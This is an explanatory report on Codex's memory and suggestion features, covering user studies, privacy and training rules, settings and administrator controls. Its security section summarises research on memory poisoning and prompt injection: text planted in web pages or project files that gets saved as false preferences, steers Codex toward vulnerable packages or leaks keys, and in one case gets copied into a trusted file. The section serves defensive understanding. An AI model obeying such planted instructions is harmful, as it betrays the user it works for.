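In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) recorded 398 occasions on which an assistant based on GPT-4 took the initiative with 18 programmers. The programmers engaged with 53 percent, didn't engage with 35 percent, and had their work disrupted by the other 12 percent. On a seven-point scale, they rated the disruption at 4.6 for a basic version that took the initiative and 1.6 for one that waited for a prompt. They didn't finish significantly faster with either version.

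This study also gives some idea of when to interrupt. Programmers were receptive just after running their program, when they had a result to discuss. A pause in typing was a poor sign that they could be interrupted, because they were often thinking hard.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to everyday work. Fifteen professional developers used an assistant in a JetBrains code editor for five days, working on their own projects. The assistant offered help 229 times. Developers opened 52 percent of the offers that came just after a commit, when they had saved a finished piece of work to the project's history. They dismissed 62 percent of the offers that came after they had rejected an AI edit.

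People can open a suggestion without accepting its advice. Only 27 percent of the participants rated the suggestions as reliable, although 66 percent felt that they finished tasks faster. Some of the researchers work for JetBrains. The number of active users also fell from 18 to 8 over the five days, so those who stayed may have liked the feature more than those who left.

Badly timed suggestions can disrupt developers' work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers interrupted while fixing a bug needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover, and up to an hour when the work involved architecture or security. It also cites a two-month study in which using feedback to delay code suggestions raised their acceptance rate from 4.9 to 18.6 percent.

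Codex's suggestions are probably well timed, because they appear when the user starts a new session and so are less likely to interrupt a task. Relevance may be the harder problem, since Codex has to pick a task from projects, messages and documents instead of commenting on one open file.

The choice of model can greatly affect how often users accept suggestions. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), simulated users immediately accepted 72 percent of the proposals from a Claude model but only 16 percent of those from Gemma, Google's family of open models. Many of Gemma's proposals came too early. For example, an assistant might offer to schedule a meeting based on an email the user hasn't read yet. Codex could make the same mistake with an unread comment in Google Docs. The simulated users were language models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people would accept.

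### What Codex users have reported

User reports about Codex's memory are anecdotal, and few describe its quality in detail. In a forum post titled *The biggest bottleneck in long-term AI coding isn't intelligence. It's memory*, someone who had used ChatGPT and Codex on one project for several months said the main difficulty had shifted from generating code to remembering decisions, such as why the team had postponed a feature. The user asked for a project memory, which is good evidence that people want one, but not evidence of how well Codex's version works.

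Another user made *Codex Memory Curator*, a set of instructions that has Codex review and clean up its memory files. It covers outdated entries, clutter, and rules that wrongly carry over from one project to another. Researchers found much the same problems in other systems, but the tool's description doesn't show how common they are in Codex.

Users have also complained about how much of their allowance these features consume. Vaughan mentions a user of Chronicle, the retired screenshot feature, who found that 572 background summaries had consumed 16 percent of a five-hour allowance. That is close to the 20 percent that the Windows user blamed on suggestions. Neither user reported any benefit, but both were writing about usage and may not have mentioned one.

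Individual users will find it hard to tell whether memory improves their results overall. Khatri estimated that an experiment would need 120 to 200 tasks to reliably detect a 10-point difference in success. Checking whether Codex remembers a single fact is much easier. The developer in the running example could open a new thread a day or two later, ask Codex to run the tests, and see whether it sets up the local database without a reminder.

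## What can go wrong with privacy and security?

Codex's memory can put private text, including other people's, where nobody expects it. It can also preserve a hostile instruction or a mistake long after the original thread ends. As of early December 2026, no leak or attack involving Codex's memory appears to be publicly known. But researchers have planted false memories in similar systems with high success rates, and Codex's safeguards only partly address the problem.

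### What leaves the computer

Codex keeps its memory files on the user's disk, but the models that write and read them run on OpenAI's servers. Vaughan wrote in April that Codex uploads memory content only in the model calls for extraction and consolidation. But extraction sends the filtered record of a whole thread, and consolidation sends notes from many threads.

Codex also sends memories to OpenAI when it uses them. Suppose the developer, when explaining the test database, named the customer whose data it contains. If that name gets into the digest, Codex sends it again with every new thread that uses memory, even one about an unrelated project.

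OpenAI doesn't encrypt the files on the disk, so other programs may be able to read them. Redaction helps protect passwords and access keys, but it may miss the name of a customer or an unannounced product because it looks like ordinary text.

Codex can also pick up sensitive text from outside the project. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case*, a security company's guide from about May 2026, warns that the Codex desktop app can read any file on the computer, even in its most restrictive permissions mode. If Codex opens a private document while looking for something else, the document's contents become part of the thread and could end up in a memory.

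### What OpenAI may use for training

Whether OpenAI may train its models on this material depends mainly on the type of account. The table combines the rules in OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* and *Data controls in ChatGPT*, both from November 2026.

| Account | May OpenAI train on the content by default? | How to change this |
|---|---|---|
| **Free, Plus and Pro** | Yes | The user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" |
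| **Business, Enterprise and Edu** | No | The organisation would have to opt in |
| **API key** | No | The organisation's owner can opt in, where OpenAI offers the option |

Memories that Codex uses in a later session have no separate exemption from training, so a Plus subscriber who has never changed the settings should assume that OpenAI may train on them.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out of training applies only to new conversations. If a user who has opted out gives a response a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. That probably includes any memories in the conversation, so rating one answer could make notes from several projects available for training.

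Codex has a separate setting, "Include environments", that controls whether OpenAI trains on additional context from the user's Codex environments. Turning off the main ChatGPT setting doesn't change it. OpenAI uses "environment" mostly for the prepared setups in which Codex Cloud runs, so this setting may not affect local memory files, but OpenAI doesn't define its scope precisely.

An employer can see an employee's work in Codex even when that work is exempt from training. Organisations that need to review what their members do can get records of Codex usage through OpenAI's Compliance API, including use on the employee's own machine.

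Deleting a memory file probably doesn't remove copies in past conversations. Kaspersky explains that when a chat uses a summary from Computer History, OpenAI stores the summary under the same rules as the rest of the chat. If ordinary Codex memories work the same way, the user would have to delete those conversations too. As of July 2026, OpenAI promised in *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions.

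### Other people's messages

Suppose a developer's colleague writes in Slack, "I'm having surgery on Monday, so ask Ben about the release." The developer asks Codex who is handling the release, and Codex finds the message. The memory saved from this thread should say only that Ben is in charge for now. But it could also include the surgery, and redaction probably wouldn't remove that detail.

The colleague wrote to a Slack channel and may not know that Codex read the message. They also can't inspect or correct a file on the developer's computer. If the developer uses a personal plan, the developer's training setting applies to the colleague's words.

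OpenAI has more specific rules for ChatGPT's connected apps, but it is unclear how far they cover Codex's local memories. OpenAI says in *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, from November, that it may train on app information from personal accounts when the main training setting is on. But as of August, it said it didn't train its general models on data taken directly from Gmail or other Google apps, or on anything derived from that data, even with the setting on.

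There are three exceptions: text the user copies in by hand, conversations the user submits as feedback, and Google data that ChatGPT includes in its response. The last could apply to Codex, which might quote an email while answering a question. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a memory based on that email would keep the protection for Google data in later threads.

Some connected sources prevent ChatGPT from saving new memories, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* (August 2026). But disconnecting an app doesn't delete what ChatGPT has already remembered. Companies on Enterprise plans can ask OpenAI to stop employees from connecting work accounts to personal ChatGPT workspaces. The block works only for supported apps and leaves existing connections in place.

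### Instructions that outlive a thread

Memory can carry a hostile instruction from a web page into later threads. The extraction model might misclassify the instruction as a user preference and save it. The note would then look like the user's own, and a later thread might have no sign that it came from a web page. Without memory, the instruction can still affect the thread in which Codex reads it, but a new thread starts without it.

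Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, compare this to two kinds of attack on websites. In one, malicious content affects a person only when a particular request brings it up. In the other, the website stores the content and delivers it to later visitors.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements. The researchers tested whether text planted in documents could make AI assistants save false memories about their users. Of the 700 test cases, 500 covered preferences and behaviour, and 200 covered actions such as using tools. The assistant wrote its own memories in one set-up, while in the other, which is closer to Codex's extraction, a separate program reviewed the conversation afterwards and decided what to save.

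GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 percent of the false preferences when it managed its own memory and 75.0 percent with the separate program. For memories meant to influence actions, the rates were 91.5 and 46.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to fool and saved only 5.5 percent of the action-related memories with the separate program.

A saved memory does harm only if the assistant later finds and uses it. When GPT-5.5 received a related task, the memory system found the action-related memory 96 percent of the time, and the assistant acted on it in 79 percent of the tests where the memory was in context. Multiplying these figures by the 46.5 percent gives an overall attack success rate of about 35 percent, assuming the stages are independent. On unrelated tasks, the system found the memory only 13 percent of the time.

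The attack's success also depended on the attacker's effort. A simpler attack from earlier research planted fewer than 5 percent of its memories on GPT-5.5. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) attributes a different attack's reported success rate of over 95 percent largely to idealised conditions. Codex's chance of saving a planted memory could be well below 46.5 percent, or above it. Nobody appears to have published a test of Codex's actual pipeline.

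### Tests on Codex itself

Gadgil and colleagues tested Codex with instructions already planted in AGENTS.md and other project files, rather than in its generated memories. They ran ten trials for each combination of model and goal. The goals were to make Codex expose a private key, install an outdated software package with known security flaws, and recommend a particular credit card.

| | Codex with GPT-5.2 | Codex with GPT-5.5 |
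|---|---|---|
| **Expose a private key** | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| **Install the vulnerable package** | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| **Recommend the credit card** | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 refused the obviously harmful instruction but usually followed the two that looked like ordinary preferences. This is a bad sign for memory, because Codex is supposed to remember preferences and project conventions. GPT-5.2's zero for the package is weak evidence of safety, because the model accepted the instruction but didn't carry it out. In one example, it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the project.

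In early trials, outside content didn't easily get agents to rewrite their own trusted files. Codex also often deleted the private-key instruction when it recognised the danger. But in Codex's memory pipeline, a separate model writes the memories after the thread has ended, so the working agent's caution may not help.

Planted text doesn't always measurably change how secure an agent's code is. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) gave two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenCode, project instructions that discouraged defensive checks in code. Across 36 tasks, the share of secure results changed by -8 to +6 percentage points, which was within the range of chance. They ran each task only once per condition and didn't test Codex.

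They also found that the model could recognize an attack and still write less secure code. In 18 sessions, its reasoning described the file as an attack. In three of those sessions, its code was less secure than the version written without the file, and in two it was more secure.

Codex can also be vulnerable when it first reads hostile text. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), attacks planted in code repositories succeeded in 23.0 percent of 640 runs of Codex with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.4, the rate was 22.6 percent without extra instructions and 22.3 percent when Codex had skills and security rules. The study didn't involve memory, but its results suggest that security rules alone offer limited protection.

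### How far the safeguards go

Pulipaka and colleagues tried several ways to stop assistants from saving planted memories. The results below are for false preferences on GPT-5.5, with the assistant managing its own memory. The last column shows the results when the attacker had adapted the attack to the defence.

| Defence | Memories planted by the original attack | Memories planted by the adapted attack |
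|---|---|---|
| **A simple instruction not to save memories from outside text** | 94.6% | 90.4% |
| **An instruction improved through repeated testing** | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| **Labels marking outside text as untrusted, with a strict reminder** | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| **The simple instruction and labels together** | 1.8% | 2.6% |

The best defences worked well on GPT-5.5 but not on every model. With the improved instruction, the adapted attack still planted 64.6 percent of the memories on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. A scanner that looks for planted text before the assistant reads a document also had some success.

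Codex's redaction safeguard isn't designed to remove false instructions. As another safeguard, the consolidation sub-agent has no network access, but it writes memory files, so it could still save a false memory for an ordinary thread to use later.

By then, the limits on ordinary threads apply. As of May, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* said that network access was off by default and gave rules for when Codex must ask before acting. But plugins can act in other services, and some automations run without approval requests. A false memory would be more dangerous in an automation than in a session the user is watching.

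The most direct safeguard excludes from memory generation any threads that used outside sources. OpenAI's examples of such sources are web search, tool search and MCP calls. *MemPoison* (2026), a study of ten agents, supports this safeguard: text returned by tools corrupted memory more often than text from users. In the same study, summarising notes partly weakened planted text, which may help Codex.

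*Codex CLI Memories* (Vaughan, 2026) listed this option as off on 1 May. When it's on, Codex won't save a developer's explanation of the test database if the thread also reads Slack through an MCP connection. The option may also not protect against a hostile instruction in a downloaded project, because OpenAI doesn't list local files among its examples of outside sources.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes this trade-off more generally. Agents do better on long tasks when they readily save and retrieve memories, but this also gives attackers more opportunities. The paper also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory attacks.

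According to *Harness Engineering*, Gemini CLI, Google's competing coding agent, keeps proposed memories in an inbox until the user reviews them. None of the other ten agents in the study had such a step. Reviewing notes takes time, and users might approve them without much thought, but if Codex added this step, a user would at least have to approve a strange instruction before Codex could treat it as a preference.

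### Honest mistakes

A memory can cause trouble without an attacker. Suppose the developer, in a hurry one afternoon, tells Codex to skip the full test suite. Codex might save this as a general preference and keep skipping the tests for weeks. The 30-day limit won't remove the memory if Codex keeps citing it.

Vaughan (2026), in *Memory Over-Personalisation in Codex CLI*, describes a smaller conflict in which a user prefers tabs but the project's settings require spaces. Codex may follow the remembered preference without mentioning the conflict. Vaughan adds that a second memory tool can repeat the same outdated preference, making it look better supported than it is.

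The main safeguard is that users can open and read Codex's memory files. *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Caswell, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's separate memory is less transparent, and that OpenAI admits users can't see all of it. But reading Codex's files helps only if the user suspects something. Someone who sees Codex skip the tests may blame the model and never look for a bad memory.

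### Private suggestions and work across apps

Suggestions can reveal private information even when they are correct. For example, a developer might open a new Codex session while sharing their screen in a team meeting. Based on an email or a document, Codex might suggest preparing for Thursday's interview at another company. The whole team would see the suggestion, even though Codex hadn't sent anything to anyone. No such case appears to have been reported.

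The approval rules don't stop suggestions from revealing private information on a shared screen, because displaying a suggestion isn't an action that needs approval. The safest precautions are to limit which private accounts Codex can use and to open the app before sharing the screen. The settings that control suggestions matter more for people who often present their work.

When OpenAI released the April update, Help Net Security's *Codex can now operate between apps. Where are the boundaries?* described how Codex could see, click and type in Mac apps while several agents worked in parallel. The article mostly repeated OpenAI's description and didn't quote an independent expert or answer the question in its headline. The Letter Two was more critical a few days later, but its concerns were about Chronicle's screenshots.

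Codex's sandbox can stop it from changing files outside a project, but offers little protection if Codex misunderstands a request while using the developer's email app. Approval prompts are more useful in that case. As of November 2026, however, users could choose to have an automatic reviewer handle eligible approval requests. This reduces interruptions, but a person may not see an action before Codex takes it.

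### Known incidents

*OpenAI's ChatGPT Computer History Feature Raises Privacy and Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes possible data breaches and prompt injection but no actual harm. The entry's summary is AI-generated.

Attackers have already targeted the memory of other agents. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on malicious add-ons that changed agents' memory files to make their effects last. They also describe a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious software package altered Claude Code's memory across projects and restarts. Anthropic fixed the specific weakness Cisco used.

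The lack of known cases involving Codex is only mildly reassuring. A planted memory can look like an ordinary preference, and a user who gets a bad recommendation weeks later has little reason to connect it to a web page that Codex once read.

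## How can users and administrators control these features?

Users can turn Codex's memory and suggestions on or off separately, keep a single project or thread out of memory, and erase everything Codex has remembered on a computer. Turning memory off doesn't erase existing memories. Administrators can enforce some settings for a whole company, but OpenAI documents fewer central controls for memory and suggestions than for the commands Codex runs and the files it edits.

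### The main switches

As of June 2026, each feature had its own setting under Settings → Personalization in the app. Turning memory off doesn't turn suggestions off, because suggestions also draw on projects and plugins. Someone who wants memory but not the background requests described on OpenAI's forum can turn off only suggestions. OpenAI doesn't say whether suggestions are on by default, but they may be, since the two forum users who noticed those requests don't seem to have turned the feature on themselves.

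Users can also turn on memory in `config.toml`, the settings file in Codex's folder, by adding `memories = true` under `[features]`. The app, the command line and the editor extension share this configuration. OpenAI's *Config basics*, an undated documentation page, lists memory as "stable" and off by default. Vaughan points out that ChatGPT's memory is separate and is controlled in ChatGPT's settings, so turning one off doesn't turn off the other.

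### Using memories and making them

Under `[memories]`, the `use_memories` setting controls whether Codex supplies existing memories to new threads, and `generate_memories` controls whether it can make memories from new threads. Both are on in OpenAI's sample configuration from September 2026.

| | **Generating on** | **Generating off** |
|---|---|---|
| **Using on** | Codex learns from new threads and applies what it has learned | Codex applies old memories but learns nothing from new threads |
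| **Using off** | Codex keeps learning but works without memory | Codex does neither, and the old files stay on the disk |

The bottom-left combination is useful for a user who suspects a bad memory is causing trouble, because they can work without memory for a few days while Codex continues to record new threads.

Turning off memory generation may not take full effect immediately. According to *Codex memories 三个选项的长期记忆实现*, the June walkthrough of the code, Codex marks whether each thread is eligible for memory when it creates the thread. Threads created before a user changes the setting keep their old mark, so Codex could still summarise them. Turning off the whole feature stops the background job.

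### One project or one thread

A project can have its own `.codex/config.toml`, which overrides the user's general settings. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says that Codex reads this file only if the user has marked the project as trusted. OpenAI lists several settings that a project file can't change, and memory isn't among them, so setting `generate_memories = false` in the file should keep that project out of memory. OpenAI doesn't give this example, so it's worth checking that it worked by searching the memory folder for the project's name a day or two later.

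For a single thread, the user can type `/memories` in the app or on the command line and choose whether the thread may use memories and whether Codex may learn from it. It's best to do this before the first prompt, because turning memory off later presumably doesn't remove the digest from the context.

OpenAI said in May that these choices don't change the user's global settings. According to the June walkthrough, however, the command-line menu saves the choice to `config.toml` and also updates the current thread. Until OpenAI clarifies this, anyone who turns memory off for one sensitive thread may want to check that it is still on for the others.

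### Plugins and outside sources

Disconnecting a plugin stops Codex from reading that service, so Codex can't base new suggestions on it. It doesn't delete memories that Codex made from earlier threads.

Users can turn off a whole MCP server in `config.toml` with `enabled = false`, or block particular tools with `disabled_tools`. For example, a developer could let Codex read Slack but not post there, if the connection has separate tools for reading and posting.

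When `disable_on_external_context` is on, Codex can mark a thread with outside material as "polluted" and leave it out of memory. The setting was off in the September sample. If Codex has already made a memory from the thread, it removes that memory from the selection, and the consolidation agent should then clean up the merged files.

The drawback is that a single Slack lookup through an MCP connection can exclude a whole thread from memory. Someone who does most of their work through Slack or Notion this way would end up with a nearly empty memory. Web search makes this worse because it is on by default, using stored copies of pages, and Codex may search without being asked.

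A developer can avoid this by using two threads, doing the Slack research in the first and then typing the conclusion into a second for the coding. Pasting the original messages into the second thread would bring the risk back, because Codex would receive any hostile text in them as part of the user's own prompt.

### Allowance, limits and models

The setting `min_rate_limit_remaining_percent` sets the percentage of the allowance that must be left for Codex to generate memories. Vaughan reported on 1 May that the default was 25. At that setting, if a user has only 20 percent of the allowance left, Codex skips memory generation until the allowance recovers. Raising the number leaves more of the allowance for ordinary work but makes memory less current.

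OpenAI has renamed several memory settings. The older names below come from OpenAI's documentation and from *feat: memories config*, a third-party copy of an early code change.

| Setting | Older name | What it controls | Reported default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `disable_on_external_context` | `no_memories_if_mcp_or_web_search` | Whether threads with outside material stay out of memory | Off (September) |
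| `extract_model` | `phase_1_model` | The model that summarises each thread | Codex chooses |
| `consolidation_model` | `phase_2_model` | The model that merges the summaries | Codex chooses |
| `max_raw_memories_for_consolidation` | `max_raw_memories_for_global` | How many memories Codex can select | 256 (June) |
| `max_rollouts_per_startup` | | How many threads Codex summarises in one round | 16 (April), 2 (June) |
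| `max_rollout_age_days` | | How old a thread can be | 30 days (April), 10 days (June) |
| `min_rollout_idle_hours` | | How long a thread must be idle | 6 hours (June) |
| `max_unused_days` | | How long an unused memory lasts | 30 days (June) |

In September, OpenAI still accepted the older name in the first row. It doesn't promise to accept the other older names, so anyone with an old settings file should update those names.

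The June figures, which come from the walkthrough, suggest that OpenAI had tightened two limits since April. With a 10-day age limit, threads from a user's last day at work will be too old by the time they return from a two-week holiday. The limit of two threads is less severe than it looks because, in the June code, any prompt in a main thread can start a round of memory generation, so Codex doesn't have to wait for the user to open a new thread.

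Vaughan's example for the two model settings uses a fast model for extraction and a stronger one for consolidation. This seems sensible because extraction runs once per thread, and a consolidation mistake ends up in files that every project shares.

A small extraction model may miss details in long threads, though. If a thread is too long, Codex cuts it down to 70 percent of the model's usable context window, keeping the beginning and the end. A model with a window of 128,000 tokens would receive at most about 90,000. If the developer explained the test database in the middle of a very long thread, the model might not receive the explanation.

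### Reading, correcting and erasing memories

Users who want to check what Codex has stored in `~/.codex/memories/` can start with the digest, `memory_summary.md`. To trace a strange entry in `MEMORY.md`, they can follow its thread ID to the matching file in `rollout_summaries/`.

Instead of editing these files, users can ask Codex to remember, change or forget something. Codex follows the request in the current thread and writes a small note in `extensions/ad_hoc/notes/`, inside the memory folder. At the next consolidation, the sub-agent merges the note into the main files. The sub-agent is instructed to treat every note as authoritative information, but never as an order.

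Codex never deletes these notes after merging them. If a user writes "forget that Northwind is a client", Codex may remove the name from `MEMORY.md` while the note still contains it. This doesn't matter for a wrong preference, but if the name is confidential, the user should also find and delete the note.

Users can also correct memory by excluding the thread it came from. Codex selects memories only from threads marked as eligible, so turning off memory generation for an old thread should remove its memory at the next consolidation. To delete the conversation itself, users must first archive it. OpenAI doesn't say whether deleting a conversation also removes the memories based on it.

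The user can erase all memories by choosing "Reset all memories" from the `/memories` menu on the command line. This empties the memory folder and the separate folder where Chronicle kept its summaries, and clears the memory records in Codex's database. It does not change the threads, their eligibility marks or the user's settings. If the memory folder is a symbolic link, which someone might use to synchronise it between computers, Codex will not clear it.

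Resetting memory may not remove the information permanently. The old threads are still on the disk and eligible to be summarised, and Codex no longer has a record of having summarised them. If memory stays on, Codex could make new memories from any thread within the age limit. To remove the information for good, a user can reset memory and then either turn it off before sending another prompt or delete the threads.

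In *Memory Lifecycle Management*, Vaughan (2026) describes a second reset command, `codex debug clear-memories`, which he says addressed complaints about memories from one project appearing in another. He also lists `/m_drop`, which removes memories that match a search term. Neither OpenAI's May documentation nor the June walkthrough mentions these commands, so the menu is the safer choice.

Turning memory off leaves the memory files in place, and Codex can use them again if the user turns memory back on. The background job that removes expired memories also stops, so a user who forgets about the files could still have them years later. The walkthrough doesn't list turning memory off as a way to delete memories.

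### What an automation may do unattended

Two settings limit what Codex can do while nobody is watching. The sandbox determines which files its commands can change and whether they can use the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. In the pull request example, the sandbox modes in OpenAI's September sample would work roughly like this:

| `sandbox_mode` | What the hourly check could do |
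|---|---|
| `read-only` (default) | Read the code and report what the reviewers want |
| `workspace-write` | Also edit the project's files, but without network access for commands unless the user allows it |
| `danger-full-access` | Run commands with no sandbox at all |

Even with `workspace-write`, an automation may not be able to finish its task, because some environments keep the project's Git folder read-only. Codex could write the missing test at 11:00 and then need approval to commit it. Users can write rules for particular commands in advance, such as allowing `git commit` but forbidding `git push`.

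Under the default approval policy, `on-request`, the model determines when Codex requests approval. This works when a user is present, but an unattended run may have to wait for a response. With `never`, Codex doesn't request approval and can do only what the sandbox allows. A `granular` policy lets the user automatically reject some kinds of request and still receive others. Setting `approvals_reviewer` to `auto_review` turns on the automatic reviewer without changing the sandbox.

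The sandbox's network setting doesn't cover plugins, MCP servers or web search, which have separate controls. So an automation in `read-only` mode could still post in Slack if its Slack plugin allows it. Users should check what each plugin can send or change before letting an automation run unattended.

*Codex settings*, a page of OpenAI's training material, advises new users to keep permissions conservative and adjust them as they learn. An automation, for example, could run in `read-only` mode for a few days before it edits anything.

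### When Enterprise and Edu accounts got the features

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* have no entry announcing Codex memory or suggestions between the April launch and 26 October 2026, so it is unclear exactly when these customers got the features.

They do contain indirect evidence. On 25 June, OpenAI told both groups that an upgrade to ChatGPT's memory would not affect Codex memory, which suggests that at least some of them had it. On 20 August, it said that Enterprise users needed Memories to use Computer History, so Enterprise accounts must have had memory by then. The evidence for Edu is weaker. Neither entry mentions context-aware suggestions.

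### What administrators can enforce

The broadest control is a workspace setting called "Allow members to use Codex Local", which covers the desktop app, the command line and the editor extension. PromptArmor reported in May that the setting was on by default for new Enterprise customers. Turning it off removes local memory, but also most of what developers use Codex for.

OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, a documentation page from June, describes two more precise methods. *Requirements* are rules that users can't override, and they cover approvals, the sandbox, web search, MCP servers and which features users can turn on. *Managed defaults* are starting values that users can change during a session, but Codex restores them the next time it starts.

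An administrator should be able to turn memory off for everyone by putting `memories = false` in the requirements, because OpenAI says to use the same feature names as in `config.toml`. OpenAI's examples turn off browser and computer use, not memory, so a company should test the setting before relying on it.

The requirements OpenAI describes don't include the narrower memory settings, such as `disable_on_external_context`. A company could make that setting a managed default, but an employee could still change it for a session. OpenAI doesn't describe a central switch for suggestions, but administrators can limit the plugins that suggestions draw on. Since 8 October, they have been able to make a plugin available, install it or disable it separately for each role.

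Requirements that an administrator sets through OpenAI's website apply only on a "best-effort basis". If Codex has no valid saved copy and can't fetch a new one, it starts without them. A requirements file stored on the computer, or delivered through the company's device management on a Mac, doesn't depend on that download.

These were the defaults for organisations, with the month in which OpenAI or PromptArmor reported each one:

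| Control | Default |
|---|---|
| Local use of Codex | On for new Enterprise customers (May) |
| Codex memory | Off until the user turns it on (May) |
| Approval for actions in connected apps | ChatGPT reads freely but asks before "important actions" (June) |
| Tasks triggered by Gmail, Slack or GitHub | Off until an administrator allows them (August) |
| Computer History | Off until an administrator grants access and the user opts in (August) |

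Since August, a member who has several ordinary roles keeps a permission if any one of them grants it. If an administrator turns off event-triggered tasks in the "contractor" role, some contractors may still have them through another role.

### A sole developer

The developer in the running example works alone on a Plus plan, mostly on public code. Memory is useful here and the privacy risk is fairly low, so the main concern is the plan's usage allowance.

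```toml
sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"

[features]
memories = true

[memories]
disable_on_external_context = false
min_rate_limit_remaining_percent = 40
```

The developer leaves `disable_on_external_context` off because most of their threads include a web search. Instead, they use `/memories` to exclude any thread that reads an unfamiliar website or project. They turn suggestions off for a week to see how much allowance that saves, and read `memory_summary.md` about once a month.

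### A consultant with confidential clients

Because all projects share one memory folder, a consultant's notes about one client could appear in a thread about another.

If a contract forbids keeping such notes, the consultant should leave memory off. Otherwise, the cleanest arrangement is a separate Codex folder for each client. Codex finds its folder through a setting called `CODEX_HOME`, which the consultant can change when starting Codex from the command line:

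```
CODEX_HOME=~/codex-client-a codex
```

Each folder has its own memories, settings and history, so the consultant has to configure Codex separately for each client. A reset clears only the folder in use. When a contract ends, the consultant can delete that client's folder without losing anything from the others, though this doesn't delete data that OpenAI already holds.

Using separate folders may not keep the plugins separate, because plugins can belong to the consultant's ChatGPT account. The consultant should turn suggestions off and disconnect a client's Slack or Notion when work for that client stops.

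### A company team

A team of 20 on an Enterprise plan wants memory for personal preferences, but has one group that handles customer records. The administrator starts with requirements for everyone:

```toml
allowed_approval_policies = ["untrusted", "on-request"]
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
allowed_web_search_modes = ["cached"]
```

These lines rule out full access to the computer and live web searches. They also rule out the `never` policy, so automations can't skip approval requests altogether. The file has no memory setting, so each member can choose whether to use memory. The team's binding rules go into AGENTS.md.

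For the group with customer records, the administrator adds the requirement `memories = false`. If this goes into a second group policy on OpenAI's website, that policy has to repeat the three lines above, because Codex applies only the first policy that matches a user. Codex also combines website policies with a requirements file on the computer, so the administrator can instead put the common rules in a file on every machine and add the memory ban to that file on the group's machines. The ban will then still apply if Codex can't reach OpenAI's policy service.

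## Why did Europe and the UK get these features later?

OpenAI made Codex users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland wait about two months for memory. It gave no reason in its launch post, its May documentation or the June notice of memory's release there. Data protection law is the most likely reason for grouping these countries together. But the law didn't prohibit the feature, and OpenAI could have finished its legal preparations before launching anywhere.

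### What arrived when

In the April launch post, OpenAI promised memory and context-aware suggestions to "EU and UK users soon", but its documentation listed a larger area, the EEA plus the UK and Switzerland. The shorter list was probably loose wording, because OpenAI was inconsistent again in June. Its release notes excluded the EU, the UK and Switzerland from Record & Replay, the feature that turns a demonstration into a skill, while OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) excluded the whole EEA as well as the UK and Switzerland.

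The delay also affected teams. Vaughan pointed out that memory would behave differently depending on where each developer was. In May, for example, Codex could remember the explanation about the test database for a developer in Boston, but a colleague in Berlin had to repeat it or write it down.

On 16 June, 61 days after the launch, OpenAI said in a post on X, reproduced by traeai (2026), that it was bringing memory, Chronicle, computer use and the Codex Chrome extension to all three regions that week. Some users may have received the features a few days later.

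The date suggestions arrived is less clear. The June notice doesn't mention them. The launch post said they would come to the EU and the UK later, but the changelog entry for the same release gave no regional limit for suggestions, though it said that computer use was unavailable in these regions and that memory worked only "where available". The June settings page made the same distinction between memory and suggestions. Suggestions may therefore have reached Europe before memory did, or at the same time without an announcement.

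It is also unclear whether the default setting differed by region. According to the changelog text in *Now in Europe*, memory was off by default in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, but in May OpenAI had described it as off by default for everyone. OpenAI may have since turned it on by default elsewhere, or it may have mentioned the default only to reassure European users. OpenAI's undated basic configuration page lists memory as off without mentioning regions, which slightly favours the second explanation.

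Computer History, the Mac feature that records clicks and typing, also came late to the three regions, but the wait was much shorter. It launched elsewhere on 13 August. The next day, Ben (2026), in *ChatGPT kann sich künftig merken, was ihr am Mac macht*, told German readers that OpenAI had given no date for its arrival there. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT can now log your Mac activity in Europe* reported that it arrived on 20 August, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes give the same date for Business customers. The feature is off by default everywhere.

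### What the law requires of a memory feature

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law and applies throughout the EEA. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, and Switzerland has a separate but similar law. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person. "This user prefers short commit messages" is personal data if OpenAI can connect it to an account, but a test command on its own isn't.

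A company needs one of six lawful bases to process personal data. For the user's own data, OpenAI might rely on the user's consent, its contract with the user, or its "legitimate interests". Consent has to be an active choice, so silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count.

Processing other people's data is harder to justify. The colleague whose Slack message mentioned surgery has no contract with OpenAI covering this and hasn't consented. OpenAI would probably have to rely on legitimate interests, which means showing that the processing is necessary and that the colleague's rights don't outweigh those interests. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in a December 2024 opinion that an assistant for users can serve a legitimate interest. But the surgery is health information, which companies generally may not process unless an exception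 also applies, such as explicit consent.

A company must collect data for specific purposes, avoid incompatible new uses, and process no more than it needs. Codex's short summaries and its time limit on unused memories help meet these requirements, but Codex also sends whole filtered threads to OpenAI and keeps every project's memories in one folder, which makes compliance harder.

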